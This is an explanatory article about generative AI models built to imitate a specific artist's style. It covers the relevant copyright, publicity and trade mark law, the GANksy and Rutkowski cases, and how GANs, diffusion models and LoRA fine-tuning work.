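# Virtual twins of living artists: AI models of an artist's style and the questions of consent, likeness and market

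## What a model of an artist's style is, and which rights it touches

A virtual twin of an artist is a generative AI model built to produce new works in that artist's recognisable style. The artist may have asked for the model or may know nothing about it. An early example is GANksy, a 2020 model trained on the work of "a certain street artist". Computer scientists use a closely related term, "style mimicry". *StyleProtect* (2025), a paper on protecting artworks from style mimicry, defines it as a model's ability to replicate an artist's unique visual style by learning from reference artworks.

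Style here means the recurring features of line, colour, composition and subject by which people recognise an artist's work, as distinct from any single work. Piet Mondrian's mature style, for instance, consists of straight lines, right angles and primary colours with black, white and grey. Style can include what an artist depicts as well as how. *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024), a law review article on copyright and image generators, points out that a painter's style may lie partly in always painting women in cafés.

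A generative image model is a program that makes new pictures, and a text-to-image model makes them from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train such a model on a very large number of captioned pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until it can produce images that fit the words. LAION, the organisation behind the datasets for the image generator Stable Diffusion, offers a collection of 5.85 billion image–text pairs from the web, gathered without the express permission of the rightsholders. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. *StyleGuard* (2025), another paper on defences, says that the set for one artist's style often contains as few as 20 works.

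A cruder method is to type a well-known artist's name into a general model, which can produce striking imitations without the user having to build anything. Foong, a legal scholar at Curtin University, gives the example of the craze for turning photographs into Studio Ghibli pictures with ChatGPT. The maker of a virtual twin, by contrast, chose the artist, collected the pictures and built a model specifically to imitate them, so the maker can hardly claim that the resemblance is a by-product.

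### Forgeries, copies and replicas

Buccafusco (2025), in *Copyrighting Style*, imagines a young painter, Leo, who spends many hours learning how an older artist, Frida, renders shadows and sunsets. He then paints his Oregon hometown, which she never painted, in her style. In a second version, Leo asks an AI model for the same picture. Either way, he sells it as his own work. Buccafusco specifies this because selling it as Frida's would be forgery, which is usually a matter for trademark law rather than copyright.

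A forgery, then, depends on a false claim of authorship. The user of a virtual twin can commit one, but the model is not itself a forgery, and neither is a picture that its seller labels honestly. (Labels do get lost. An anonymous artist told the US Copyright Office that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation. Nobody has to forge a signature for a viewer to draw the wrong conclusion from that.)

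People build a virtual twin to get pictures that the artist never made, rather than copies of existing ones. Some models, however, store training pictures closely enough to reproduce them, which is called memorisation. A twin that does this can produce copies as well as imitations of the artist's style, and the law treats the two separately.

A digital replica imitates the person. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, from July 2024, addresses replicas that "convincingly appear to be the actual individual", such as a cloned voice or a fake video, and recommends a federal law against them that would not cover style. A virtual twin of a painter doesn't have to reproduce the painter's face or voice. Style and likeness are harder to separate for a singer, because much of what listeners recognise in the work is the voice.

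### Idea, expression and a map of Manhattan

Copyright protects a particular expression but not the idea, method or style behind it, a rule lawyers call the idea–expression distinction. The US Copyright Act of 1976 denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The list does not include style, and courts have had to decide whether it belongs there. The Supreme Court had already used drawing as an example in 1879, when it said that the copyright in a book about perspective gives its author no exclusive right to draw in perspective. In 1972 a federal court in Illinois made a similar point about Cubism. Picasso might own the copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but other painters could paint three women in a Cubist manner if they did not substantially copy his specific expression of the idea.

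The best-known American case on a visual artist's style seems at first to protect style. Saul Steinberg drew the cover of *The New Yorker* for 29 March 1976. It shows a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, then the Hudson River, then the rest of the United States as a beige rectangle, with China, Japan and Russia tiny on the horizon. In 1984 Columbia Pictures advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster based on the cover. The poster shows the view east instead, across the Atlantic to a few European landmarks and Moscow, with the film's three main characters at the front. Steinberg sued, and in June 1987 Judge Louis Stanton ruled for him in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* without a full trial and set a September hearing on damages, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

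The judge accepted that anyone was free to use the idea of drawing the world as a self-absorbed New Yorker sees it. But he also wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'", a sentence lawyers have quoted ever since, and he found Steinberg's sketchy, whimsical line and spiky lettering in the poster.

However, the illustrator had copied more than the style, taking the composition and many of the details of one particular picture. Both pictures give a bird's-eye view over the edge of Manhattan and across a river to the world beyond. They show about four city blocks in detail and grow sparser with distance, with a band of red marking the horizon and a narrow strip of blue wash for the sky. The judge also compared the façades, windows, cars and signs, and thought that many in one picture could be mistaken for those in the other.

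Sobel reads the Steinberg ruling as mainly about style, and the judge's emphasis supports him. Copyright doctrine also supports him, because elements that are not protected individually can form protected expression in combination, and a style is such a combination. Buccafusco thinks Steinberg would win even under a stricter rule, because the illustrator applied Steinberg's style to substantially the same view of New York. Under that rule, Steinberg's copyright would not cover a similar drawing of Washington or Beijing.

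Buccafusco's reading seems the safer guide for virtual twins. If the studio had commissioned a drawing of a dentist's waiting room in Steinberg's style, nearly everything on the judge's list would have been missing except the line and the lettering, and it is hard to believe he would have granted judgment on those alone. He could rule as he did because he had two specific pictures to compare.

The painter Hayuk, whose work uses overlapping rays of bright colour, sued Starbucks over an advertising campaign. She alleged that an agency working for the company had approached her about the campaign, and that after she declined, the advertisements looked like her work. She claimed that Starbucks had taken the "core" of her work as a whole, not that any advertisement closely copied a particular painting. In 2016 a federal court in New York dismissed the copyright claim, holding that she had to show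 substantial similarity to a specific work and that her "core" amounted to style or ideas.

The output of a good virtual twin usually resembles the artist's work as a whole rather than any particular picture, which makes it more like the Starbucks campaign than the film poster. Buccafusco proposes that courts ask whether the defendant copied both the expressive form and the subject of one specific work. In his example, a generated picture of Snoop Dogg in the style of the painter Jean-Michel Basquiat would not infringe, because Basquiat, as far as anyone knows, never painted Snoop Dogg. A generated picture of Fab 5 Freddy might infringe, because Basquiat did paint him, and a court would then have to compare the two portraits.

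This is a proposal, not settled law. Sobel objects that courts sometimes protect expression spread over several works. In 1995, a California court let the owner of sixteen James Bond films stop a car commercial that was not substantially similar to any one of them. But that case concerned a fictional character, and Sobel concedes that courts hesitate to combine works in this way elsewhere. Bracha takes the opposite view in the same law journal, holding that copyright has never protected a creator's general style.

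Critics also question whether the law should leave style unprotected. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out their case: style is the main source of value in many creative fields, and AI has made imitation more widespread, more accurate and more likely to replace the original. If so, the old reasons for leaving style unprotected may have weakened, even though the legal categories have not changed. The paper also gives the counterargument that exclusive rights over stylistic features could give a few creators control over very broad areas of creative work.

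### The legal interests

Copyright is only one of the rights an artist might invoke. The table gives a rough test for each right. The details vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

| Legal interest | The test in one line | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Did someone copy protected expression from a particular work, so that the two are substantially similar? | The work |
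| Moral rights | Did someone deny the artist credit for a work, or treat the work in a derogatory way? | The artist, but by way of a work |
| Right of publicity | Did someone use a person's name, image or voice commercially without permission? | The person |
| False endorsement (US) or passing off (UK) | Would the use of the artist's name or reputation mislead buyers into thinking that the artist made or backs the product? | The person, or the goodwill of the artist's business |
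| Trade mark | Would buyers be likely to confuse the source of the goods because of a name, sign or distinctive look? | A sign in use in trade |

The copyright in an artist's work often belongs to someone else. A wildlife painter sold the copyright in his painting of a cardinal and later painted another, very similar cardinal. The buyer objected, but in 1978 a federal appeals court found no infringement. If copyright covered style, the buyer might have had a claim on the way the man painted birds. Artists who want copyright to cover style should perhaps worry more about this risk.

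Moral rights stay with the artist after such a sale, but they give little help against a twin. They protect the artist's own works from being shown without credit or damaged. US law, for example, lets the artist prevent the destruction of a work "of recognized stature". A new picture in the artist's manner is not the artist's work, so these rights don't apply unless the picture is falsely attributed to the artist, as a forgery is.

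The rights that attach to a person fit the complaint better, at least where a name is involved. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a 2023 suit against companies behind image generators, visual artists objected to a published list of artists' names. According to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* of the case, false endorsement depends on whether a reasonably prudent consumer would conclude that those artists endorsed the product. It is much less clear whether publicity rights protect a style with no name attached. State statutes do not mention style, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, though they may protect one that the public closely identifies with a performer. In cases that did not involve painters or illustrators, a federal court in Texas recognised "performing style" as part of a person's identity in 1999, while one in New York refused in 2008 to read that state's statute so broadly.

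Artists have had some success with trade dress, the branch of trade mark law that protects the distinctive look of a product. In 1992 a federal court in New York temporarily barred a company from selling art in the distinctive style of a series called "Women in Cafés". A court in Georgia ruled the other way in a similar dispute in 1998. The look also has to be fairly specific. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes the judge in *Andersen* as saying that the artists had no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings" as such. He let their claim go forward on all the elements together with the use of their names.

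### Four acts of consent

When people ask whether an artist consented to a virtual twin, they may have any of four acts in mind.

1. Use of the works in training. The pictures go into a dataset, perhaps among billions of others. Training involves copying, so the interest at stake is copyright, and the person who can give permission is the copyright owner.
2. Making a model of that artist alone. Fine-tuning also copies the works, and the Copyright Office thinks that training a system on an artist's own works to imitate their style can sometimes support an infringement claim. But no interest in the table protects an artist against being singled out as such.
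3. Use of the artist's name. The name may serve as the title of the model, as a word in the prompt or as a selling point. Publicity rights, false endorsement and trade mark all bear on this, and a maker can avoid much of the trouble by leaving the name off.
4. Sale of the output. Copyright applies if a picture reproduces protected expression from a particular work, and passing off applies if the seller misleads buyers about who made it. An honestly labelled picture of something the artist never painted may well escape both.

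Permission for one of these does not cover the others. An illustrator could license her portfolio for a general dataset and still refuse to have a model made of her work alone. Another could commission such a model, put his name on it and let people use it freely, provided nobody sells the pictures. An artist who has sold the copyrights may have no say over training but still have a valid claim against anyone who uses the artist's name to advertise the result.

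## GANksy, the 2020 model of a street artist

In September 2020, the web developer Matt Round trained an image generator on photographs of street art and named it GANksy. He wrote on his website, VOLE.wtf, that he had used "the portfolio of a certain street artist". Nearly everyone who covered the project assumed he meant Banksy, the anonymous British artist who stencils satirical pictures on public walls.

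### The training and the sale

Round's original description, quoted in Boing Boing's *GANksy disturbing AI powered street art* (2020), mentions "hundreds of street art photos" and "thousands of iterations". He used StyleGAN2, which the chip maker Nvidia designed. Inverse's *GANksy is the uncanny AI street art 2020 deserves* points out that the same type of network produced the invented faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist. The training took five days, according to Jhala's *An AI bot has figured out how to draw like Banksy* (2020).

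Round then put 256 of the resulting pictures up for sale. Each title combines one of the 256 possible eight-digit binary numbers with a word, as in "00111111: warrior". Each buyer got exclusive ownership of a digital file with GANksy's signature. The first picture cost £1, and every sale raised the price of the next by £1.

On that schedule the *n*th picture sells for *n* pounds, so all 256 would bring in 1 + 2 + … + 256 = (256 × 257) / 2 = £32,896. This total is calculated from the advertised prices and is not income that Round has reported. Most of it would come from the later sales, since the first 128 bring in only £8,256. Round had sold 83 pictures by 30 October, according to *An AI bot is making Banksy-inspired art* (2020), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post. Those sales would have brought in £3,486. Banksy's painting *Show Me the Monet* had sold for £7.6 million at Sotheby's the week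 before.

According to VOLE.wtf's current project page, *GANksy*, the team sold all 256 pictures and then deleted the model. A GAN can make another picture from every new list of random numbers, so without the deletion the buyers would have had only Round's word that there would be no more. Deletion also prevented other people from using the model. The page now adds that the project involved no prompting and "no hoovering up the internet". Neither phrase is in the 2020 text that Boing Boing quotes, and both seem intended to distance GANksy from later text-to-image models.

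### How a GAN learns

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One of them, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The other, the discriminator, takes any picture and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture came from the training set and not from the generator. At first the generator's pictures are noise and the discriminator's scores are worthless. Training repeats a short cycle:

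1. The generator makes a batch of pictures from fresh random numbers.
2. The discriminator scores these pictures and a batch of real photographs.
3. The training program adjusts the discriminator slightly, so that photographs would score higher and generated pictures lower.
4. The program adjusts the generator slightly, so that its pictures would score higher with the discriminator.

Computer scientists write the contest as a single formula, the minimax objective:

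$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *x* is a real photograph and *D(x)* is the discriminator's score for it. *z* is a list of random numbers, *G(z)* is the picture the generator makes from it, and *D(G(z))* is that picture's score. 𝔼 is an average, over photographs in the first term and over random lists in the second. Since the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never above zero, the sum is at most zero, and it gets close to zero only when the discriminator is nearly always right. Training the discriminator pushes the sum up ("max"), and training the generator, which affects only the second term, pushes it down ("min").

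Suppose the discriminator gives photographs 0.9 and generated pictures 0.1. The sum is then log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can only give everything 0.5, the sum falls to about −1.39. In theory training ends there, with generated pictures that the discriminator cannot tell from the photographs. (StyleGAN2 trains its generator on a variant of the second term, because the original version teaches it very little while the discriminator is still rejecting everything.)

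The formula does not reward originality. A generator that reproduced the training photographs exactly, in the right proportions, would satisfy it perfectly. However, the generator never receives a photograph as input. It learns about the photographs only through corrections derived from the discriminator's scores, and those corrections are only as good as the discriminator.

Nvidia's researchers trained the face version of StyleGAN on tens of thousands of portraits, cropped so that the eyes fall in roughly the same place. With only a few hundred photographs, a discriminator can start to recognise individual ones, and its scores then do little to help the generator learn what street art looks like in general.

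Even a small set of a few hundred photographs of stencils on walls supplies thousands of examples of texture, because each photograph contains many patches of masonry and many edges of sprayed paint. But a particular figure may appear only a handful of times, at different sizes and angles. The point of a picture may also depend on the street around it or the week's news, which no number of photographs of the wall would supply.

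Round told Jhala that street art was so varied and dependent on context that the model learned some forms and textures but had "no high-level understanding of specific objects or themes". Later makers of virtual twins mostly avoided this problem by fine-tuning a large model that could already draw objects.

### Did it look like Banksy?

When Jhala asked whether Banksy might sue, Round answered that there was "absolutely nothing resembling any of Banksy's work in the output", and that even the tone and style were different. He made the same case to prospective buyers on the website Product Hunt, writing in *GANksy, A.I. street artist* that the model "isn't mimicking its training set" and had a style of its own. But for legal reasons, he would not say which artist had inspired the project.

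The press mostly disagreed with him. In *An AI bot has been taught to create surreal, Banksy-esque artworks*, Waite (2020) called the resemblance "undeniable", and designboom found the style "remarkably similar". Jhala saw only a "superficial likeness".

Round and the same reporters roughly agree about what the model learned, but disagree about whether texture and general form are enough to count as Banksy's style. The reporters also listed what was missing. Waite saw much less of the figures and messages in the pictures than in Banksy's work. Highsnobiety described contorted figures and mostly illegible text. The kottke.org blog post *GANksy* said the pictures had the feel of Banksy's art and of the surfaces he paints on, "but little of the meaning", and compared them to album covers for Nine Inch Nails and Radiohead.

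They might be for most painters, but Banksy's pictures depend heavily on a recognisable figure and a joke, and a model that can draw neither captures perhaps half of his style. Round's claim that nothing resembled Banksy still goes too far. The reporters recognised the resemblance without a caption, although the project's name had already suggested Banksy.

### Four permissions

The likeness matters less to the question of consent than one might expect. That question covers four separate acts: training on the works, modelling one artist, using the name and selling the output.

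Round's statement about the portfolio is close to an admission that he trained GANksy on Banksy's work, and his denial of resemblance concerns only the output, not the training. The Jakarta Post was more careful, saying only that some of the pictures were "probably" Banksy's. Street art usually enters a dataset as photographs, and a photograph can have a separate copyright from the work on the wall. In *Full Colour Black Limited v The artist known as "Banksy" & Anor*, a dispute over Banksy merchandise, the London High Court judge Nicklin (2026) explained that a licence from the photographer does not give anyone the right to reproduce the artwork in the photograph. Round would have needed permission for both, unless an exception to copyright covered him.

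The statement also bears on the second act, since "a certain street artist" refers to one person. Refusing to name that artist doesn't change whose permission was missing. If the Jakarta Post's wording is more accurate, GANksy was a model of a genre, and a number of other street artists could say that nobody asked their permission.

Round left Banksy's name out of his text but put it in the title with one letter changed. The joke works only on people who think of Banksy when they read it. Press reports of a likeness are relevant because they show that the title and pictures brought Banksy to mind, as his name would have. But Round told buyers plainly on the page that a neural network had made the pictures, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying £1 thinking this was a real Banksy.

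Banksy's lack of consent is clearest for the sale. Pest Control, the company that authenticates his work, holds an exclusive worldwide licence of his copyrights. In a website notice that Nicklin quotes, it asks people not to use Banksy's images "for any commercial purposes". Round could reply that he sold none of Banksy's images, and nobody in the coverage matched a GANksy picture to a particular Banksy.

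Banksy had been much more generous about copying that made no money. He wrote that "copyright is for losers", and in 2010 and 2011 his website encouraged people to download his works for "amusement and activism", though not for profit, according to The Art Newspaper's *Banksy loses trademark battle over his famous Flower Thrower image* (2020). Round called GANksy "a fun, creative project", and if he had never sold its pictures, he might have argued that Banksy would approve. That would have been a stretch, since Banksy was writing about downloading pictures and not about training a model on them, and the argument became much weaker once Round charged for the pictures.

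### What Banksy could have done

Banksy's best copyright claim would probably have been about GANksy's training, because he would not have needed to find a GANksy picture that copied a substantial part of one of his. However, Bonadio and Jean-Baptiste (2021) explain in *Banksy's Battle with Trade Mark Law* that Pest Control would have to show in court that it had obtained its rights from the artist, which would reveal his name. They think this would dispel his mystery and affect the value of his art.

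People who used Banksy's work commercially knew that his anonymity made it hard for him to sue. Full Colour Black, a company that licenses photographs of street art for greeting cards and clothing, had been in dispute with Pest Control since 2011. That November its director, Andrew Gallagher, wrote to Pest Control that in any legal action Banksy himself would "have to give evidence to prove the creation of the works". Nicklin found that Banksy's side had turned to trade marks because copyright litigation put his anonymity at risk. As a company, Pest Control could own a trade mark and enforce it without Banksy having to appear.

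That plan was in trouble the month Round launched GANksy. On 14 September 2020 the European Union's trade mark office ruled on Pest Control's registration of *Flower Thrower*, Banksy's picture of a masked man about to throw a bouquet. EUIPO's *Cancellation No 33 843 C (Invalidity)* (2020) declared the mark invalid for everything it covered, from paints and posters to handbags. Full Colour Black had argued that Pest Control never meant to use the picture as a brand and registered it only because Banksy could not rely on copyright. Pest Control in effect defended that reason, arguing that others were exploiting the fact that he could not enforce his rights without harming his public persona, and that stopping them was a "legitimate objective".

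Banksy had weakened that answer himself. In October 2019 he opened a shop in Croydon, south London, called Gross Domestic Product, and said he had made the stock to satisfy the categories of trade mark law. The office concluded that he was not trying to win customers, "but only to circumvent the law", and found bad faith. It added that an anonymous artist may be unable to prove that he owns copyright in his graffiti. Bonadio and Jean-Baptiste think the bad-faith ruling was fair, but they reject the office's suggestion that illegal graffiti may have no copyright at all. They see no reason why someone who draws a wonderful picture with a stolen pencil should lose the copyright in it.

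A lawyer advising Banksy in October 2020 would therefore have had good reason for caution. In May 2021 Pest Control lost a second mark, for the monkey with the sandwich board reading "Laugh now". The outlook improved in November 2022, when a board of appeal restored that mark (Pryor 2022, *The last laugh?*).

Even secure trademarks on Banksy's images would have done little against GANksy, because its output contained no recognisable flower thrower or monkey. A trademark on the word "Banksy" would have been more useful, given GANksy's name. But the page openly stated that the pictures came from a neural network, so Pest Control would have found it hard to show confusion, either for trademark infringement or for passing off.

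A 2022 dispute suggests what a stronger case might look like. The clothing chain Guess, under a licence from Full Colour Black, filled a shop window in London's Regent Street with an image from *Flower Thrower* and the words "with graffiti by Banksy". Nicklin thought shoppers would naturally have assumed that Guess had a deal with the artist. Even then, Banksy first responded on Instagram rather than in court. He posted a photograph of the window and invited shoplifters to help themselves, since Guess had helped itself to his work. Crowds gathered and the shop closed for a time.

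This was effective, but it still put Banksy's anonymity at risk. Full Colour Black sued him and Pest Control for libel in 2023 and reserved the right to ask the court to make him identify himself. It dropped the claim in March 2025. In April 2026 the court ruled that Banksy and his company could recover their defence costs, according to *Banksy Wins Costs After Art Biz Drops £1.4M Libel Claim* (Lennox, 2026).

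Banksy seems to have taken no public action against GANksy. Jhala's article, the Jakarta Post's and the other coverage of the project named here include no comment from him or Pest Control. His silence doesn't imply permission. He usually stays silent, and a reply would have given free publicity to pictures that then cost less than £100 each. When Reuters' *In search of Banksy* (2026) set out what the agency called his true identity, Pest Control answered only that the artist "has decided to say nothing". His lawyer disputed many of the details without confirming or denying the name. Even after such a report, Banksy would still have to confirm his identity in court to bring a copyright suit.

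### Clones and successors in 2020

In July 2020 Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, published a short essay comparing generative models to human clones. The essay, in issue 205 of his newsletter *Import AI*, asks readers to imagine a cheap way of cloning people to do particular jobs, and then to replace the word "clones" with "generative models". Clark expects that most people would be comfortable with a thousand copies of an excellent chef, but less so with a thousand Andy Warhols or Georgia O'Keeffes, because those would change the culture that everyone else lives in. He adds that only a few organisations can do the cloning, that the copies are imperfect, and that nobody can see inside them any better than inside the originals.

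On the public's behalf, Clark wanted the cloners to explain what values their clone has and how they decided that this was the right person to clone. He says at the outset that he is "putting aside the ethical issues of cloning", which leaves out the wishes of the person being cloned, the first issue for a virtual twin. He was writing about large-scale systems controlled by a few organisations, but his assumption about who would have the technology was soon out of date, at least for small models. Two months later, a web developer made a rough version of one artist in five days.

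By then the design platform Urbancoolab had already tried something similar with a dead artist, the painter Jean-Michel Basquiat. On 12 August 2020, the 32nd anniversary of his death, it released ten pictures in his style made by a program named Stich (the company writes it STiCH). The subjects included Michelle Obama, Idris Elba, Jay-Z and Snoop Dogg. The Snoop Dogg picture is a real counterpart to Buccafusco's example of a picture that would not infringe, Snoop Dogg as Basquiat might have painted him.

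Design Week's *Could AI continue artists' legacies after their deaths?* draws on an interview with Idris Mootee, a co-founder of the company, to describe the method. The program generated hundreds of possible arrangements of lines and shapes and selected parts of them to make an outline. GANs then rendered the picture, and another algorithm blended the elements together. Mootee said that the training set was just 40 of Basquiat's works. The launch announcement, Artdaily's *Urbancoolab's AI artist STiCH resurrects Basquiat on anniversary of his death*, instead cites "thousands of images" and more than 730 hours of study. Both image counts could be right if the company first built a general model from museum and street art collections and then narrowed it to Basquiat, as the announcement seems to describe. Forty pictures alone would be very few for a GAN, for the same reasons that GANksy's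 few hundred were.

Urbancoolab was far more open than Round about whose style it was imitating. It named Basquiat, said it was bringing him "back to life" and called the project "a form of spiritual succession". Mootee compared the program to an artist studying another artist, "except this person doesn't sleep or drink coffee". One Design Week reader commented that the money would be better spent on new talent than on "forging the old". The pictures were openly labelled, so they were not forgeries, but the announcement did present them as work Basquiat might have made "if the artist were alive today", and he could not object. Neither article mentions permission from his estate or from the celebrities in the portraits.

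## Greg Rutkowski, Hollie Mengert and models made by users

Matt Round needed five days to train GANksy, and hardly anyone could make out an object in its pictures. Two years later, people with no programming skill could use Stable Diffusion to make a fairly convincing dragon in a living painter's style in about a minute. The British company Stability AI had released this text-to-image model in August 2022, and anyone could download it for free. Users could soon imitate an artist's style by typing the artist's name in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model on the artist's pictures.

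Greg Rutkowski is a Polish painter of fantasy scenes whose name became popular in prompts for AI image generators. Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, discovered that a stranger had fine-tuned a model on her work.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion has no pair of competing networks like a GAN's. It is a diffusion model, and the network at its centre has one task, which is to estimate noise. During training, a program takes a captioned picture and adds random noise to it, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the picture all but disappears. The network receives the noisy picture, a number for the amount of noise, and the caption. It estimates the noise, and the program adjusts the network so that the estimate would have been slightly better. Averaged over a very large number of pictures, training reduces this quantity:

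$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here *ε* is the noise the program added, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the picture with noise of level *t*, and *c* is the caption converted into numbers. The network, *ε<sub>θ</sub>*, outputs the estimate. The expression adds up the squared errors over the whole picture, so it is zero only when the estimate is perfect.

A network can't do this well without learning what pictures look like. If the caption is "a wizard on a cliff" and the picture is nearly all noise, the network needs a good idea of how wizards and cliffs usually look to work out which specks don't belong. To make a new picture, the program uses the same ability with no picture underneath:

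1. It fills the canvas with random noise.
2. The network estimates which part of the canvas is noise, given the prompt.
3. The program removes some of that estimated noise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often 20 to 50 times, until a picture remains.

The early rounds mostly settle the composition and the large areas of light and dark, and the later ones fill in edges and texture. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end, which is one reason it runs on a home computer.)

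The prompt steers every round. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the words into numbers that the image network uses for its estimate. On its own this steers rather weakly, so the program usually makes two estimates per round, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

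The user can set *s*, and 7.5 is a common value. Suppose that at one point on the canvas the estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it. The program then uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50, which increases the prompt's effect from 0.04 to 0.30.

### What an artist's name does in a prompt

If enough captions in the training set pair a name with pictures, the name pushes each estimate towards what those pictures have in common. The model doesn't look the name up in a list of artists. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, found an example of this in 2021 with CLIP+VQGAN, an older text-to-image generator. The prompt "Internet Infrastructure" gave her greyish rocks hung with dripping webpages. When she added the name of James Gurney, the painter of the *Dinotopia* books, she got a painterly landscape in late afternoon light. When she used the name of an invented artist, Carmine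 Nottyors, the pictures also had a distinct style, different from that of a second invented artist.

An artist's name changes a generated picture less when the prompt contains many other instructions. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures generated with and without an artist's name, keeping the starting noise and the rest of the prompt the same. For SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, the average similarity score between the two pictures was 0.571 with short prompts and 0.738 with the longer prompts people write in practice. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, 14.7% named one artist and another 10.8% named several.

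### Fine-tuning and the arithmetic of LoRA

Prompting for an artist's style fails when the model's training data included few of that artist's pictures, as was the case for most working illustrators in 2022. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the missing pictures. On 26 August 2022 Google announced DreamBooth, a technique for training a finished model to depict a new person, object or style from as few as three to five images. The technologist Andy Baio writes in *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) that Google withheld the code because people might use the generated images to mislead viewers. Eleven days after the announcement, an Amazon engineer published a working version for Stable Diffusion. Baio tried the technique on 30 photographs of himself, which took about 20 minutes and cost about 40 cents.

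DreamBooth in this form adjusts numbers throughout the model, so the result is a complete new model that takes up as much space as the old one. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids this. A neural network keeps most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Take a matrix *W* with 768 rows and 768 columns, a size that occurs in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It holds 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two much thinner matrices, whose product it adds:

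$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* has 768 rows and 4 columns, and *A* has 4 rows and 768 columns. Each holds 3,072 numbers, for a total of 6,144, about 1% of 589,824. The product *BA* is a 768 by 768 matrix, so the sum is defined.

The 4 is the rank, and it limits what the add-on can do. *A* reduces the 768 numbers coming into the layer to 4, and *B* expands those 4 into 768 corrections. At rank 16, the add-on could make more varied corrections but would need 24,576 numbers, about 4% of the original. *B* normally starts as all zeros, so *W'* equals *W* and the model draws exactly as it did before until training changes *B*.

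Such a small correction can be enough because the base model can already draw princesses and forests, and the add-on only has to change how it draws them. GANksy started without that ability.

LoRA made virtual twins easier to make because training so few numbers needs much less memory, and an ordinary gaming computer can often do it. It also made them easier to share because the maker only has to publish *A* and *B*. At two bytes per number, the add-on in the example takes up about 12 kilobytes, compared with about 1.2 megabytes for the full matrix. Anyone who already has Stable Diffusion can download dozens of styles and switch between them.

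Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 231,252 models from Civitai, the leading site for sharing image-generation models. Of these, 221,304 were LoRAs or similar add-ons, and only 9,948 could generate pictures by themselves. Artists' styles are only part of what people share there, since about half of all models carry the tag "character". Some LoRAs also take longer to make than Baio's copy of himself. Training one for Flux, a larger and newer model, takes about five hours, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024).

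Fine-tuning also weakens a remedy many artists have asked for, keeping their work out of large training sets. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model trained without paintings or illustrations, then taught individual styles from a few examples each. It did about as well as models that had seen a great deal of art. The researchers had hoped to offer a way of building image models that respects artists' consent, and they acknowledge that the result complicates the case for opt-in rules. If a few examples are enough, a model can learn an artist's style from a published portfolio.

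### Greg Rutkowski

Rutkowski has painted for Dungeons & Dragons, Magic: The Gathering and several video games. A month after Stable Diffusion came out, MIT Technology Review profiled him in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). Lexica, a website that tracked more than ten million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, showed about 93,000 uses of his name. The names of Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared around 2,000 times or fewer. He later told the BBC, for *Digital artist's work copied more times than Picasso*, that his name had been used more than 400,000 times.

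Estimates of how often prompts include Rutkowski's name vary widely. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) reports it in 41% of 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024) reports it in 9.58% of the DiffusionDB prompts that mention anyone by name. In *Civiverse* (2024), which covers Civitai from September 2023 to April 2024, he is again the most popular artist, with around 1% of prompts or less. Lexica's 93,000 is also less than 1% of its ten million images.

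The 41% figure seems peculiar to its sample. Nearly two thirds of those prompts also mention ArtStation, the portfolio site where Rutkowski posted his work, which suggests that enthusiasts were copying one another's prompts. The lower figures are probably closer to ordinary use, though even 1% of all prompts is a great many pictures made using one artist's name.

Rutkowski's name became a common prompt partly because he is prolific and much of his work is online in good quality. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had also offered his name as an example prompt. When he uploaded his pictures, he wrote English descriptions of them, partly for blind and partially sighted people, and these gave the model words matched to each image. Over time, people began adding his name to improve the quality of their images. Many probably wanted a good-looking picture of a dragon and had no particular interest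 in Rutkowski. Users of CLIP+VQGAN had similarly noticed that adding Gurney's name tended to produce great results.

At first Rutkowski thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name, to see whether a piece he had worked on was out yet, and found pictures that carried his name but weren't his. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he told MIT Technology Review. He expected that people would soon be unable to find his real work. He didn't blame the users, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but he thought it was starting to threaten his career and other artists'.

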